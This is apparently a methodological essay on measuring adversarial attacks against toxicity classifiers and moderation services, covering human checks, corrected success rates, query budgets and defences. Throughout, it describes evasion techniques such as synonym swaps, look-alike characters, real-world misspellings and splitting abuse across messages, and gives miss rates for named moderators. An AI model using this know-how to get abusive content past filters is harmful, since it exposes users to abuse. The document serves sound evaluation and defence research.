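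Perspective will close at the end of 2026, and until then only people who already have access can use it. Jigsaw handled new requests only until February, according to the API's closing notice.

Perspective's verdicts had already shifted over the years. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which roughly halved the number of toxic prompts. Such a shift changes both which seed texts count as attempts and which edits succeed.

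Hartmann and colleagues are releasing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that people can study the service after it closes. This dataset can't show how Perspective would have scored a newly edited comment. A tester could train a model to imitate the scores and attack that model instead, but the results would measure how well the attack works on the imitation.

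## Checking that the edited text is still toxic

ToxicTrap counted its change of "idiots" to "organisations" as a success, although the classifier correctly labeled the result benign. Morris (2020) argues in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that the flaw in such cases may lie in the model that approved the edit rather than in the classifier under attack.

The still-toxic rate is the share of successful edited texts that people still judge toxic. A success rate alone also counts edited texts that are no longer toxic, which the classifier labels correctly. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combines automatic measures with human judgments, finds that most attacks fool the classifier but that their texts often read unnaturally and don't properly keep the original label.

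### Why the limits on edits let bad substitutes through

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced with WordNet synonyms in AG News items. Only 20.2 percent of the replacements matched the original word's sense in the text. 75.4 percent matched a different sense of the word, as when "recommend" in a film review becomes "urge". Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

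Other sources of substitutes did worse by this standard. On average, 0.22 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, and about 27 had no relation to the word in WordNet. When BERT filled in the blank, an average of only 0.08 of its 30 suggestions were synonyms in the right sense.

Chiang and Lee found that the similarity limits mostly fail to remove the bad candidates. Word similarity separated true synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, but hardly separated true synonyms from synonyms for a different sense of the word. Sentence similarity didn't help even with opposites, because replacing words with their opposites lowered the score about as much as replacing them with true synonyms. Replacing up to ten words of a text with random common words left the average similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher.

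These tests used news text, and the 20.2 percent doesn't measure how often edited text is still toxic. WordNet is too strict a standard for insults, because an abusive comment stays abusive when one insult replaces another, even if their meanings differ. Zhu and colleagues give changing "imbecile" to "knucklehead" as an example of a good edit, and it would be good whether or not WordNet lists the two words together. The finding about sentence similarity is more worrying for a tester, because a similarity threshold that allows words to be replaced with their opposites will also allow "achievements" in place of "stupidity".

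### What happens when the limits are strict

A tester could tighten the limits until people approve of the results. Morris, Lifland and colleagues did this with TextFooler in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning of a review, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of a genetic search averaged 2.70.

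They then raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added LanguageTool, a grammar checker. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5): before, after | Success rate: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |

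The word limit caused most of the drop in success rates. Removing it raised the rates again to between 52.9 and 87.1 percent, while removing the grammar check raised them by about 1 point.

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. This seems to overstate the models' robustness, because a strict similarity limit rejects good edits along with bad ones. Chiang and Lee found that other forms of a word are closer to it in the word vectors than its true synonyms are, so a high minimum similarity favours edits like "film" to "films". The grammar check doesn't reliably catch the errors that result. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors.

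For a toxicity test, a minimum of 0.9 could easily rule out the most important edit, replacing a common insult with a less familiar one. The strict attack would then have a low success rate even though a person with a good vocabulary could get past the classifier. Looser limits followed by a human check are a better choice.

### What the edit has to preserve

Morris and colleagues sort the requirements for an edit into four kinds. An edit may have to preserve the meaning, keep the grammar correct, stay close to the original letter by letter, or leave no sign that anyone changed the text. Which of these apply depends on the attacker's goal.

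The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) says that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and faulty syntax, so edits that introduce them are hard to use against a real system. A practical attack would therefore have to go unnoticed and preserve grammar and meaning.

This doesn't fit abuse very well. A forged review fails if readers notice something wrong with it, but "You are a clueless clwon" still insults its reader. The poster needs the abuse to be legible, but doesn't need good grammar or an unnoticed edit. Hosseini and colleagues required only that the abusive content survive. Morris and colleagues accept that some attackers need less, and give the example of a pirated document altered to get past a filter. People who download it know about the changes and don't mind as long as they can read it.

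Preserving a comment's meaning is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep it toxic. Replacing "clown" with "liar" changes the accusation, but the comment is still an insult. Replacing a swear word with "lousy" keeps the opinion but may remove the offence.

Naturalness is still worth measuring separately. Zhu and colleagues require it because a language model can easily detect unnatural text, so a platform could add a second filter for garbled comments. But many ordinary comments contain typos and broken grammar, so blocking all such text would remove many harmless posts. A tester should report how many successful edits seem natural, and count the unnatural ones as successes if people still find them toxic.

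### Running the human check

Judges should see one text at a time without knowing whether a program edited it, and no judge should see both versions of the same comment. A judge who has read the original knows what a misspelt word is supposed to be, and may recognize an insult that a new reader couldn't make out.

The judges also need to rate unedited seed texts, mixed in with the edited ones, as a baseline. Suppose they call 92 percent of the seeds toxic and 80 percent of the edited texts. The edits then account for only about 12 of the 20 points by which the edited texts fall short of 100 percent. The other 8 come from comments the judges didn't consider toxic even before the edits. The mix should also include some benign texts, so that "toxic" isn't always the right answer.

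Raters need separate questions about toxicity and naturalness. A single quality score would not show whether a text failed because the insult was gone or because the sentence was clumsy. Morris and colleagues also warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes when the texts differ by only a few words but have different meanings.

Judges should use the definition of "toxic" that the classifier is supposed to apply. Zhu and colleagues told their judges to count any request about sexual activity as toxic, even a non-explicit one. Under a definition that broad, a comment could lose its insult and still count as toxic for another reason.

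Finally, the tester should report how far the judges agreed. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when most texts are toxic. If two judges each call 90 texts in 100 toxic at random, they will agree on about 82 of them by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement and $D_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If the two judges actually agree on 90 texts, alpha is $1 - 0.10/0.18$, or only about 0.44. An alpha of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

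Few published checks do all of this. Shen and colleagues report an alpha of 0.788 for their check of edited hate speech, which means their judges disagreed about a fifth as often as chance would predict. But the judges were three of the researchers, and they had to know the original target to tell whether a text still targeted the same group.

For *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) used a check that was closer to blind. Five crowd workers rated each edited text from 1 to 5 without the original beside it, and a toxic label counted as preserved if the median rating was above 3. In three sets of abusive comments, 80.7 to 81.3 percent of labels were preserved. In reviews and tweets about climate change, which were labeled as positive or negative, only 48.3 to 52.4 percent were. The rate may be higher for abusive comments because many contain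 more than one insult, so an edit that removes one leaves the rest.

A tester can't safely compare such rates between papers. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that, on financial news, 59 percent of the texts from its own attack and 50 percent of those from a rival attack kept their label. It warns that these rates depend on the instructions, the strictness of the judges and the dataset, so they are mainly useful for comparing attacks within one study.

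### TaeBench's filters

*TaeBench* is the largest attempt to clean up edited toxic texts. Zhu and colleagues ran 25 attack recipes against three of their own classifiers, trying to get toxic text classified as benign. Twenty of the recipes were variants of ToxicTrap, and the others were DeepWordBug, TextBugger, TextFooler, PWWS and A2T. Together they produced 936,742 edited texts, two-thirds of them from ToxicTrap.

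Four automatic filters then reduced the collection:

1. The first removed exact duplicates.
2. LanguageTool removed texts with poor grammar, such as a plural noun with a singular verb.
3. A classifier trained on 2,370 human judgments removed texts that seemed unnatural.
4. Two models had to agree that a text was toxic. One was Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model that received five worked examples. The other was a toxicity classifier retrained on human judgments of edited texts.

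After each step, three people judged the toxicity of a random sample of 200 texts and three judged the texts' naturalness. A fourth person settled any disagreement.

| Step | Texts left | Judged toxic | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 936,742 | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Naturalness classifier | 401,782 | 87.97% | 85.25% |
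| Toxicity models | 264,672 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

The grammar check discarded about 50,000 texts without improving either share, which supports the view that grammar is a poor indicator of whether a text is still abusive. Only the toxicity models noticeably raised the share of toxic texts.

If the samples are representative, this last filter removed about three times as many toxic texts (about 104,000) as non-toxic ones (about 33,000). Its two models were not especially accurate. Mistral was right 76 percent of the time. The other model reached an F1 of 94 percent, but a filter that kept everything would score about the same on a set in which 88.5 percent of the texts are toxic.

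The filter kept a text only if both of its models classified it as toxic, so it discarded any toxic edit that fooled either model. Those edits may be the most dangerous ones, because an edit that fools both the original classifier and a filter model is probably more likely to fool a third system. TaeBench may therefore understate how well such attacks transfer.

The improvement from 88.53 to 94.17 percent is also uncertain. With 200 texts in each sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from just above zero to about 11 points. The interval for the difference in naturalness includes zero.

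Judges were allowed to look at the original when an edited text was hard to understand, so they weren't blind. Zhu and colleagues report no measure of agreement between judges. They also report no ratings of the unedited seeds, so we can't tell how much of the 11.5 percent that judges called non-toxic was due to the edits. Some of it may not have been, since annotators in Gil and colleagues' check of HotFlip-style misspellings called only 89.8 percent of the original toxic comments toxic.

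### Four moderators on the filtered texts

Zhu and colleagues submitted the test portion of TaeBench to four moderation systems: Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier; OpenAI's moderation service; the first version of Llama Guard; and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that puts checks around a language model (here GPT-3.5). They also submitted the edited benign texts from their separate search for false alarms.

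| Moderator | Jigsaw: toxic texts missed, benign texts flagged | Tweets: toxic texts missed, benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.94%, 60.30% | 7.31%, 49.60% |
| OpenAI moderation | 21.68%, 33.40% | 36.41%, 2.38% |
| Detoxify | 36.20%, 81.27% | 36.13%, 2.38% |
| Llama Guard | 77.22%, 3.49% | 67.37%, 3.17% |

NeMo Guardrails missed far fewer toxic texts than Llama Guard, but it also flagged 60.30 percent of the edited benign texts from Jigsaw, compared with 3.49 percent for Llama Guard. Misses alone are a poor measure of robustness because a moderator could avoid them all by flagging everything. If we average the share of toxic texts caught and the share of benign texts passed, OpenAI's service comes first on the Jigsaw texts with 72 percent, followed by NeMo Guardrails with 65, Llama Guard with 60 and Detoxify with 41.

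The attacks had searched for benign texts that toxicity classifiers get wrong, so the false-alarm rates don't describe ordinary comments. Two of the three classifiers they used in the search were trained on Jigsaw comments, as Detoxify was, which probably explains much of Detoxify's 81.27 percent false-alarm rate. The tweet rates come from only 126 benign texts, so 2.38 percent is three tweets.

A low miss rate also needs correcting for texts that are no longer toxic, which make up about 5.8 percent of the filtered texts. If NeMo Guardrails passed all of them, then most of its 8.94 percent miss rate on the Jigsaw texts came from correct verdicts, and it missed only about 3 percent of the texts that were still toxic. The same correction would lower Llama Guard's miss rate only from 77 to 76 percent.

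### Misses that the edits did not cause

A moderation system that misses an edited comment might have missed the unedited version too. Zhu and colleagues report the miss rates on unedited toxic texts for three of the four systems, but not for NeMo Guardrails.

| Moderator | Missed before editing: Jigsaw, tweets | Missed after editing: Jigsaw, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 43.83%, 26.78% | 77.22%, 67.37% |
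| OpenAI moderation | 24.10%, 24.86% | 21.68%, 36.41% |
| Detoxify | 9.14%, 17.84% | 36.20%, 36.13% |

Llama Guard missed 43.83 percent of the Jigsaw comments before anyone edited them, perhaps because its rules target more serious content than rude remarks. So more than half of its 77.22 percent figure may have little to do with the attacks.

If $m_s$ is the miss rate on the seeds and $m_e$ the miss rate on the edited texts, a rough estimate of the share of caught texts that the edits got through is

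$$\frac{m_e - m_s}{1 - m_s}.$$

This estimate assumes that if the moderator missed a comment before the edit, it also misses it afterwards. The estimate for Llama Guard is 59 percent on Jigsaw and 55 percent on tweets, and for Detoxify it is 30 and 22 percent. For OpenAI's service it is 15 percent on tweets and slightly negative on Jigsaw, as if the edits had made the abuse easier to detect.

In this one case the miss rate falls from the seeds to the edited texts, although Zhu and colleagues say that it rises and take this as a sign that the attacks work. It probably falls because the two figures cover different comments. The unedited figure includes every toxic comment in the test set, but the edited texts come only from comments that one of the local classifiers had flagged, since the attacks skip the rest. Bespalov and colleagues' similar classifier flagged only 59.76 percent of the toxic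 Jigsaw comments, so the attacked comments were probably the more obvious ones, and OpenAI's service would have missed fewer than 24.10 percent of them.

The estimates for Jigsaw are therefore probably too low. The tweet estimates should be closer, because Bespalov and colleagues' tweet classifier flagged 96.62 percent of the toxic tweets and so left few out. The figures for edited texts are also distorted, because a seed with twenty edited versions counts twenty times.

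A tester can avoid these problems by keeping each edited text paired with its seed. For each seed the moderator flagged, the tester can then calculate the share of its edited texts that pass. Averaging these shares gives the useful figure, with each seed counted once.

### Correcting the success rate

Once the tester knows the still-toxic rate, the correction is a multiplication:

$$\text{corrected success rate} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{still-toxic rate}.$$

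This gives the share of attempts that produced a still-toxic text that fooled the classifier. The judged texts must be a random sample of the successful edits. The table applies the correction to Shen and colleagues' direct attacks on Perspective.

| Attack | Success rate | Still hateful | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, identity words protected | 85.2% | 95.4% | 81.3% |
| TextBugger | 84.9% | 84.6% | 71.8% |
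| TextFooler | 96.6% | 73.3% | 70.8% |
| PWWS | 93.3% | 71.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepWordBug | 78.2% | 76.0% | 59.4% |
| Paraphrase | 82.4% | 34.8% | 28.7% |

After the correction, the TextFooler run with protected identity words ranks first, 10.5 points above the unrestricted run, although its raw success rate was 11 points lower. Protecting those words lowered the raw success rate far less than Morris and colleagues' general tightening of constraints did on reviews, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

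The evidence for the improvement is thin, because Shen and colleagues sampled only 30 texts per attack and detector. The 73.3 percent fits 22 texts out of 30. The 95.4 percent can't be a share of 30, and the closest match is 21 out of 22. If those counts are right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the still-hateful rate runs from 56 to 86 percent without the rule and from 78 to 99 percent with it. The corrected rate could then be from 54 to 83 percent without the rule and from 67 to 85 percent with it.

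The two ranges overlap heavily. If we also allow for the limited number of seed texts, the 10.5-point gain has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it could be zero. The order of TextBugger and TextFooler is also uncertain, since they are 1 point apart. The similar rise on TweetHate is some evidence that the gain is real.

Judging more edited texts gives a more precise estimate of the share that are still toxic. If that share is about 85 percent, the margin of error is about 13 points with 30 judged texts and about 5 points with 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts.

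If a search stops at an edit that removes the abuse, it may miss a valid edit, so even a precise corrected rate can understate the classifier's weakness. When judges reject an edited text, the tester can forbid that substitution and rerun the search on the seed text.

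## Computing a success rate and comparing it with others

The tester can compute a success rate from four counts. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 toxic comments, the classifier flags 800, the attack edits 720 of those so that the classifier no longer flags them, and judges rate 540 of the 720 edited comments as still toxic.

### Choosing the denominator

The attack runs only on the 800 comments that the classifier flagged, and it succeeds on 720 of them, so the raw success rate is 720/800, or 90 percent. The judges rejected 180 of those 720 edited texts. If those count as failures, the corrected success rate is 540/800, or 67.5 percent.

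Before the attack, the classifier missed 200 of the 1,000 comments, or 20 percent. If someone attacked every comment it flagged, it would miss another 540, or 74 percent in all. With $m$ for the miss rate before the attack and $s$ for the corrected success rate, the new miss rate is

$$m + (1 - m)\,s = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.675 = 0.74.$$

A paper could report the same run in several ways.

| Calculation | Result |
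|---|---|
| All 720 successes, divided by the 800 attacked comments | 90% |
| The 540 still-toxic successes, divided by the 800 attacked comments | 67.5% |
| The 540, divided by the 620 attacks left after dropping the rejected texts | 87.1% |
| The 720, divided by all 1,000 comments | 72% |
| The 540, divided by all 1,000 comments | 54% |
| All 740 missed toxic comments, divided by 1,000 | 74% |

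The 87.1 percent figure is easy to inflate. If the attack had removed the insult from the 80 comments it failed on, judges would have rejected those too, and the rate would have risen to 100 percent.

Dividing by all 1,000 comments makes a weak classifier look robust. Suppose a second classifier flags only 500 and the attack gets 450 of those past it. The raw success rate is again 90 percent, but dividing by 1,000 gives 45 percent, compared with 72 percent for the first classifier. The second classifier looks better only because it had already missed half of the abuse. The same change of denominator would lower ToxicTrap's success rate on the two-class Jigsaw classifier from 99.27 percent to 59.3 percent.

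A paper can use both denominators. Meng and colleagues first define the success rate over all test examples, but in their experiments they count only the examples the model classified correctly, so that the model's accuracy on unedited text doesn't distort the result.

### How precise a test of 120 texts is

Suppose the tester had attacked only 120 comments, about as many as Shen and colleagues did, and 81 attacks had produced a still-toxic success. The rate is again 67.5 percent, but another sample of comments could easily have given 62 or 73. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. For an observed rate $p$ on $n$ attacked texts, it is

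$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. Here it runs from 59 to 75 percent. With all 800 comments, it would run from 64 to 71 percent.

The simpler formula $p \pm z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ is unreliable for rates near 100 percent. For TextFooler's 97.5 percent on TweetHate, it gives a range of 94.7 to 100.3 percent, and a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. The Wilson interval is 93 to 99 percent.

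When two attacks run on the same texts, the tester should compare them text by text. Against Perspective, TextBugger succeeded on 84.9 percent of attempts and DeepWordBug on 78.2 percent, which fits 101 and 93 successes out of 119 texts. The published totals don't show how many texts both attacks succeeded on, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. If TextBugger succeeded on the same 93 texts and 8 more, it is very probably the better attack, because two equally good attacks would produce a result this one-sided less than 1 percent of the time. But if TextBugger alone succeeded on 20 texts and DeepWordBug alone on 12, two equally good attacks would produce a gap at least that large about 22 percent of the time.

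These intervals also assume that the texts are independent. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service on 38,539 edited Jigsaw texts. The simple formula gives a margin of only 0.4 points for that many texts, but many of them are versions of the same comments, so the real margin is wider.

### Success against the query budget

A single success rate hides how many queries the attack needed. If the tester records the query at which each attack succeeded, one run without a limit gives the success rate at every limit:

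$$S(B) = \frac{\text{texts with a still-toxic success within } B \text{ queries}}{\text{texts attacked}}.$$

For the invented test, the curve might look like this.

| Query limit per comment | Still-toxic successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 2% |
| 50 | 120 | 15% |
| 100 | 320 | 40% |
| 200 | 480 | 60% |
| None | 540 | 67.5% |

With a ranked search, the early part of the curve depends heavily on comment length. Ranking the words in a 50-word comment takes 51 queries, so no attack on it can succeed before the 52nd.

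An attack that has the higher success rate after a few queries can fall behind another as the number of queries grows. Yoo and colleagues plotted success for up to 20,000 queries on Yelp reviews and up to 3,000 on shorter reviews and sentence pairs. On both sets of reviews, searches that ranked the words did well within a few queries, but the full greedy and beam searches eventually overtook them. On sentence pairs, ranking the words used more queries than it saved.

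*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a similar pattern on film reviews and yes-or-no questions. TextFooler succeeded on many texts early, but then its success rate levelled off. After a few hundred queries, a search called BFF had the highest success rate. BFF can return to an earlier version of the text when further edits to the current one don't help, while TextFooler can't undo its edits.

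In Yu and colleagues' decision-only tests, two population-based searches did poorly up to 2,000 queries, then improved quickly but never caught up with TextHacker. Papers that use different query limits may therefore rank the same attacks differently.

### The best of several attacks

Suppose a second attack succeeds on 480 of the same 800 comments while leaving them toxic, and the first attack also succeeded on 400 of those 480. At least one attack then succeeds on 540 + 480 − 400 = 620 comments, or 77.5 percent. This best-of-several rate is higher than the best single attack's rate whenever another attack succeeds on a comment where the best one fails.

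The combined success rate of several attacks is more useful than the rate of a single attack for judging how weak a classifier is, since an attacker can try more than one method. The tester should add up the queries used by all the attacks.

A search can also combine edits from different attacks. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced ANTHRO, an attack that takes its misspellings from real posts. Against a BERT classifier of toxic comments, ANTHRO succeeded on 72 percent of attempts and TextBugger on 76 percent. A search that could choose from both attacks' edits for each word succeeded on 82 percent.

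Comparing one attack's best-of-several success rate with another's single-attempt rate is misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with harmful requests. One paper had reported 89 percent success for its own method, which picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and 31 percent for a rival, which got only one response. If each response has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98 percent.

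An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same text to a classifier that always gives it the same verdict. If the search has random steps, though, each restart is another chance to succeed, so papers should report the number of restarts.

### Why misses need false alarms beside them

In TaeBench, NeMo Guardrails missed the least abuse but also flagged many harmless texts. Lowering a classifier's threshold similarly catches more abuse but flags more harmless texts. Suppose the 1,000 toxic comments come from a site with 100,000 comments, and the tester tries a lower threshold.

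| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged before the attack | 800 | 900 |
| Corrected success rate | 67.5% | 40% |
| Toxic comments missed after the attack | 740 | 460 |
| Benign comments flagged | 1,980 (2%) | 9,900 (10%) |

The lower threshold misses far fewer toxic comments, but it also flags five times as many harmless ones. Even without an attack, moderators would find 11 harmless comments for every toxic one among the flagged comments.

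To compare two classifiers fairly, a tester can set their thresholds so that both flag the same share of ordinary benign comments, say 2 percent, and then run the attack.

### A checklist for two published rates

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. For attacks on toxicity classifiers, a reader can check seven things:

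1. **Seed texts.** Both tests should start from the same comments and count as attempts only those that the classifier first flagged.
2. **Threshold.** The score that counts as "benign" should be the same, and so should the types of abuse that the verdict covers.
3. **Limits on edits.** With deletion ranking against BERT on Yelp reviews, Yoo and colleagues got success rates of 33.7, 54.3 and 91.9 percent under three sets of allowed edits.
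4. **Search.** A reader should check whether the search ran on the classifier itself or on a stand-in, and whether the rate covers one attack or the best of several.
5. **Query budget.** Both rates should come from the same point on the budget curve.
6. **Model version.** Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, resubmitted four edited texts from older papers to Perspective in 2022. Their scores had once been between 0.07 and 0.27 and were now between 0.55 and 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, all four old successes had become failures, while at 0.7 one still got through.
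7. **Human check.** Both papers should report how many successful edits people still found toxic, under a similar definition.

The last item needs extra care when a program does the judging. If $\alpha$ is the true still-toxic rate, the program will on average report

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of toxic texts it recognises and FPR is the share of harmless texts it wrongly calls toxic. Suppose 75 percent of the successful edits from two attacks are still toxic, and the FPR is 10 percent for both. If the program recognises 95 percent of toxic texts after synonym swaps but only 80 percent after misspellings, it will report still-toxic rates of 74 and 62.5 percent for two attacks that are equally good. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each attack and each system under test.

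### Two figures that look comparable

Shen and colleagues report that TextFooler succeeded on 97.4 percent of attempts against OpenAI's moderation service. Zhu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 21.68 percent against the same service, using edited Jigsaw comments. By themselves, these figures don't show that OpenAI had fixed most of the problem or that TextFooler is far stronger than the other attacks.

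| | Shen and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seed texts | Hateful texts by language models, all flagged by the service | Jigsaw comments that a local classifier flagged |
| Denominator | About 114 attacked texts | 38,539 edited texts |
| Search | TextFooler, on the service itself | 25 recipes, on three local classifiers |
| Limits on edits | TextFooler's | Different for each recipe |
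| Queries to the service per text | 222 on average | 1 |
| Model version | Not given | text-moderation-007 |
| Human check | 92.6% of sampled successes still hateful, not deducted from the rate | 94.17% of sampled texts toxic after filtering |

The two tests differ on almost every item, but the search probably matters most. Running the search on a RoBERTa stand-in lowered TextFooler's rate to 32.7 percent, which would account for about 65 of the 76 points between the two papers' figures. The rest could come from the seeds, the edits, the filtering or a different version of the service. Nobody can tell from the published numbers how much each of these contributed.

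A tester can make later comparisons easier by saving each seed text's original score, the edited text and its score, the number of queries, and each judge's answer. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a comparison often cannot be corrected afterwards without such detailed records.

### Why the success rate isn't the escape rate on a platform

In the invented test, the classifier missed 74 percent of toxic comments after the attack. A platform would see that figure only if every poster whose comment it blocked ran the same search. If the authors of a share $u$ of those comments try to get around the classifier, and succeed at a rate $s$, the share of all toxic comments that get past it is

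$$m + (1 - m)\,u\,s.$$

If 2 percent of blocked comments come from people who run the search, the share of toxic comments that get through rises from 20 percent to only 21.1 percent. If people misspell words by hand in another 20 percent of blocked comments and succeed 15 percent of the time, that adds 2.4 points, more than twice as much as the search. These values are invented too, and a test of the classifier can't measure $u$.

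The platform also affects $s$. A poster searching through a live comment box has to submit every version they try. DeepWordBug used an average of 126 queries per text against Perspective. If a platform suspended accounts after five rejected comments and the classifier rejected nearly every version, the poster would go through about 25 accounts to get one comment posted, assuming the platform shows its scores. Shen and colleagues point out that a service could also watch for a long run of very similar texts.

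Platforms can use user reports and human review to remove abuse that the classifier missed. They usually do so after the comment has appeared, so this reduces the number of people who see it more than the number of abusive comments that get through.

Posters can also use methods that the search doesn't include. Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about 2 million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. They studied 94 users whose messages the filter had masked at least once. These users respelled words, used code words and sent messages to test what the filter would allow. They also split sentences across several messages, a method that none of the attacks in earlier sections uses. This can defeat a filter that judges each message separately.

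The Roblox study shows that people search for gaps by hand, but it can't show how common this is, because Kaushik and colleagues chose users whom the filter had already caught. They may also have lost some evidence of these searches when they removed duplicates. Their software dropped messages that were more than 85 percent similar to another, which would often include a message resent with one letter changed.

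### Whether search-generated edits look like real ones

People choose different edits from those most attacks use. *MTTM* (2023), a paper on testing moderation software, sorted toxic messages that real users had deliberately altered into eleven kinds of edit. Homophones, words that sound like the original, accounted for 36.4 percent, abbreviations for 15.7 percent, switches to another language for 14.9 percent and split words for 6.6 percent. Of these four, only split words have a close match in TextBugger or DeepWordBug. The paper covers two languages, so the shares may not hold for English alone.

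Le and colleagues checked how many machine-made misspellings of offensive words occur in real comments. On Reddit, they used five words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. For news sites, they used more than 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments.

| Source of the misspellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
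| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

Most of TextBugger's misspellings never appeared in the news comments. The figures for DeepWordBug are less informative, because Le and colleagues describe it as substituting look-alike characters, while the original attack mostly uses ordinary letters. ANTHRO was bound to do well because it collects its spellings from real posts, including Reddit and news comments.

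ANTHRO groups words that sound alike and differ by only a letter or so, then uses a ranked search to decide which words to misspell. Crowd workers and professional annotators both found its texts more human-like than TextBugger's and closer to the original meaning.

A spelling from a real post can still look wrong in a new sentence. Ye and colleagues put one such spelling into each comment, and crowd workers accepted 78.4 percent of the 1,707 results that remained after an attention check.

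Realistic spellings don't make the attack much weaker, since ANTHRO's success rates were close to TextBugger's. The search seems to matter more. When Le and colleagues misspelled a random quarter of the words in toxic comments, using spellings from real posts, Perspective still caught 90 percent of the comments, down from 95 percent. With half the words misspelled, it caught 82 percent. When a search chose the words and could also use TextBugger's edits, Perspective caught only 12 percent.

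Le and colleagues call these figures precision, but precision is always 100 percent on a set that contains only toxic texts, so they must mean the share of toxic texts the classifier caught. The extra edits from TextBugger may explain part of the difference between 82 and 12 percent. Even so, a poster who misspells words without testing the misspellings on the classifier probably evades it far less often than an attack success rate suggests.

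## Testing again after a defence

To reduce how often edits get past a classifier, a tester can clean the text before the classifier reads it, retrain the classifier, combine it with other models, or use a method that proves some verdicts can't change. They then have to test again. The quickest retest is to resubmit the edited texts that worked before, but almost any defence looks good on that test.

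### Cleaning the text

Character normalisation turns look-alike characters back into ordinary letters and removes stray punctuation and spaces inside words, which can undo some edits completely. In one ToxicTrap example, Bespalov and colleagues got a hateful tweet past the classifier by replacing the second "t" in "traitors" with a look-alike Unicode character. Changing that character back to "t" restores the original tweet, which the classifier had flagged.

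Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, put an early filter of this kind in front of Perspective. They took 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website and made 1,000 altered versions of each at two levels of damage. A program picked random letters in the toxic words and swapped them for look-alikes, repeated them, or inserted punctuation or spaces. The filter searched each comment for disguised forms of 23 listed words and phrases and restored the plain spelling.

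At the heavier level of damage, Perspective alone scored the altered versions below 0.5 on average for 22 of the 24 comments. With the filter, the average was within 0.03 of the original score for 20 comments, and the largest drop was 0.26. The filter roughly doubled processing time.

This test was easy for the filter. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built the word list from the same 24 comments, so it already contained every word the filter had to find. The edits were random, whereas a search would look for disguises that the filter misses. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano name swapped letters, one of DeepWordBug's four edits, as a harder case for later work. They also didn't measure how often the filter matches a harmless word to a listed insult.

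A spelling corrector needs no list of insults, but it can choose the wrong word. "Fol" could be "fool", "foil" or "for". If the corrector replaces a misspelled insult with a harmless word, the corrector itself removes the insult, and an attack can search for misspellings that have this effect. Spelling correction also doesn't stop attacks that use synonyms.

### Retraining on adversarial examples

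Adversarial training adds edited texts to the training data under the labels of their seed texts. If $L$ is the loss, $y$ the label of a training text $x$, and $x'$ the edited version that the attack produces, the training looks for the classifier $F$ that minimises the average of

$$L(F(x), y) + \lambda\, L(F(x'), y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the edited texts.

Bespalov and colleagues first train the classifier on ordinary text. They then attack part of the training data, add the edited texts, and train again. In their procedure for training on several attacks, they generate the edited texts only once, so these texts show the weaknesses of the first version of the classifier, and the retrained version may have others.

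The edited text keeps its seed's label even if the edit removed the abuse. If an edit replaced "idiots" with "organisations", the comment would still enter the training data as toxic and teach the classifier to flag harmless text.

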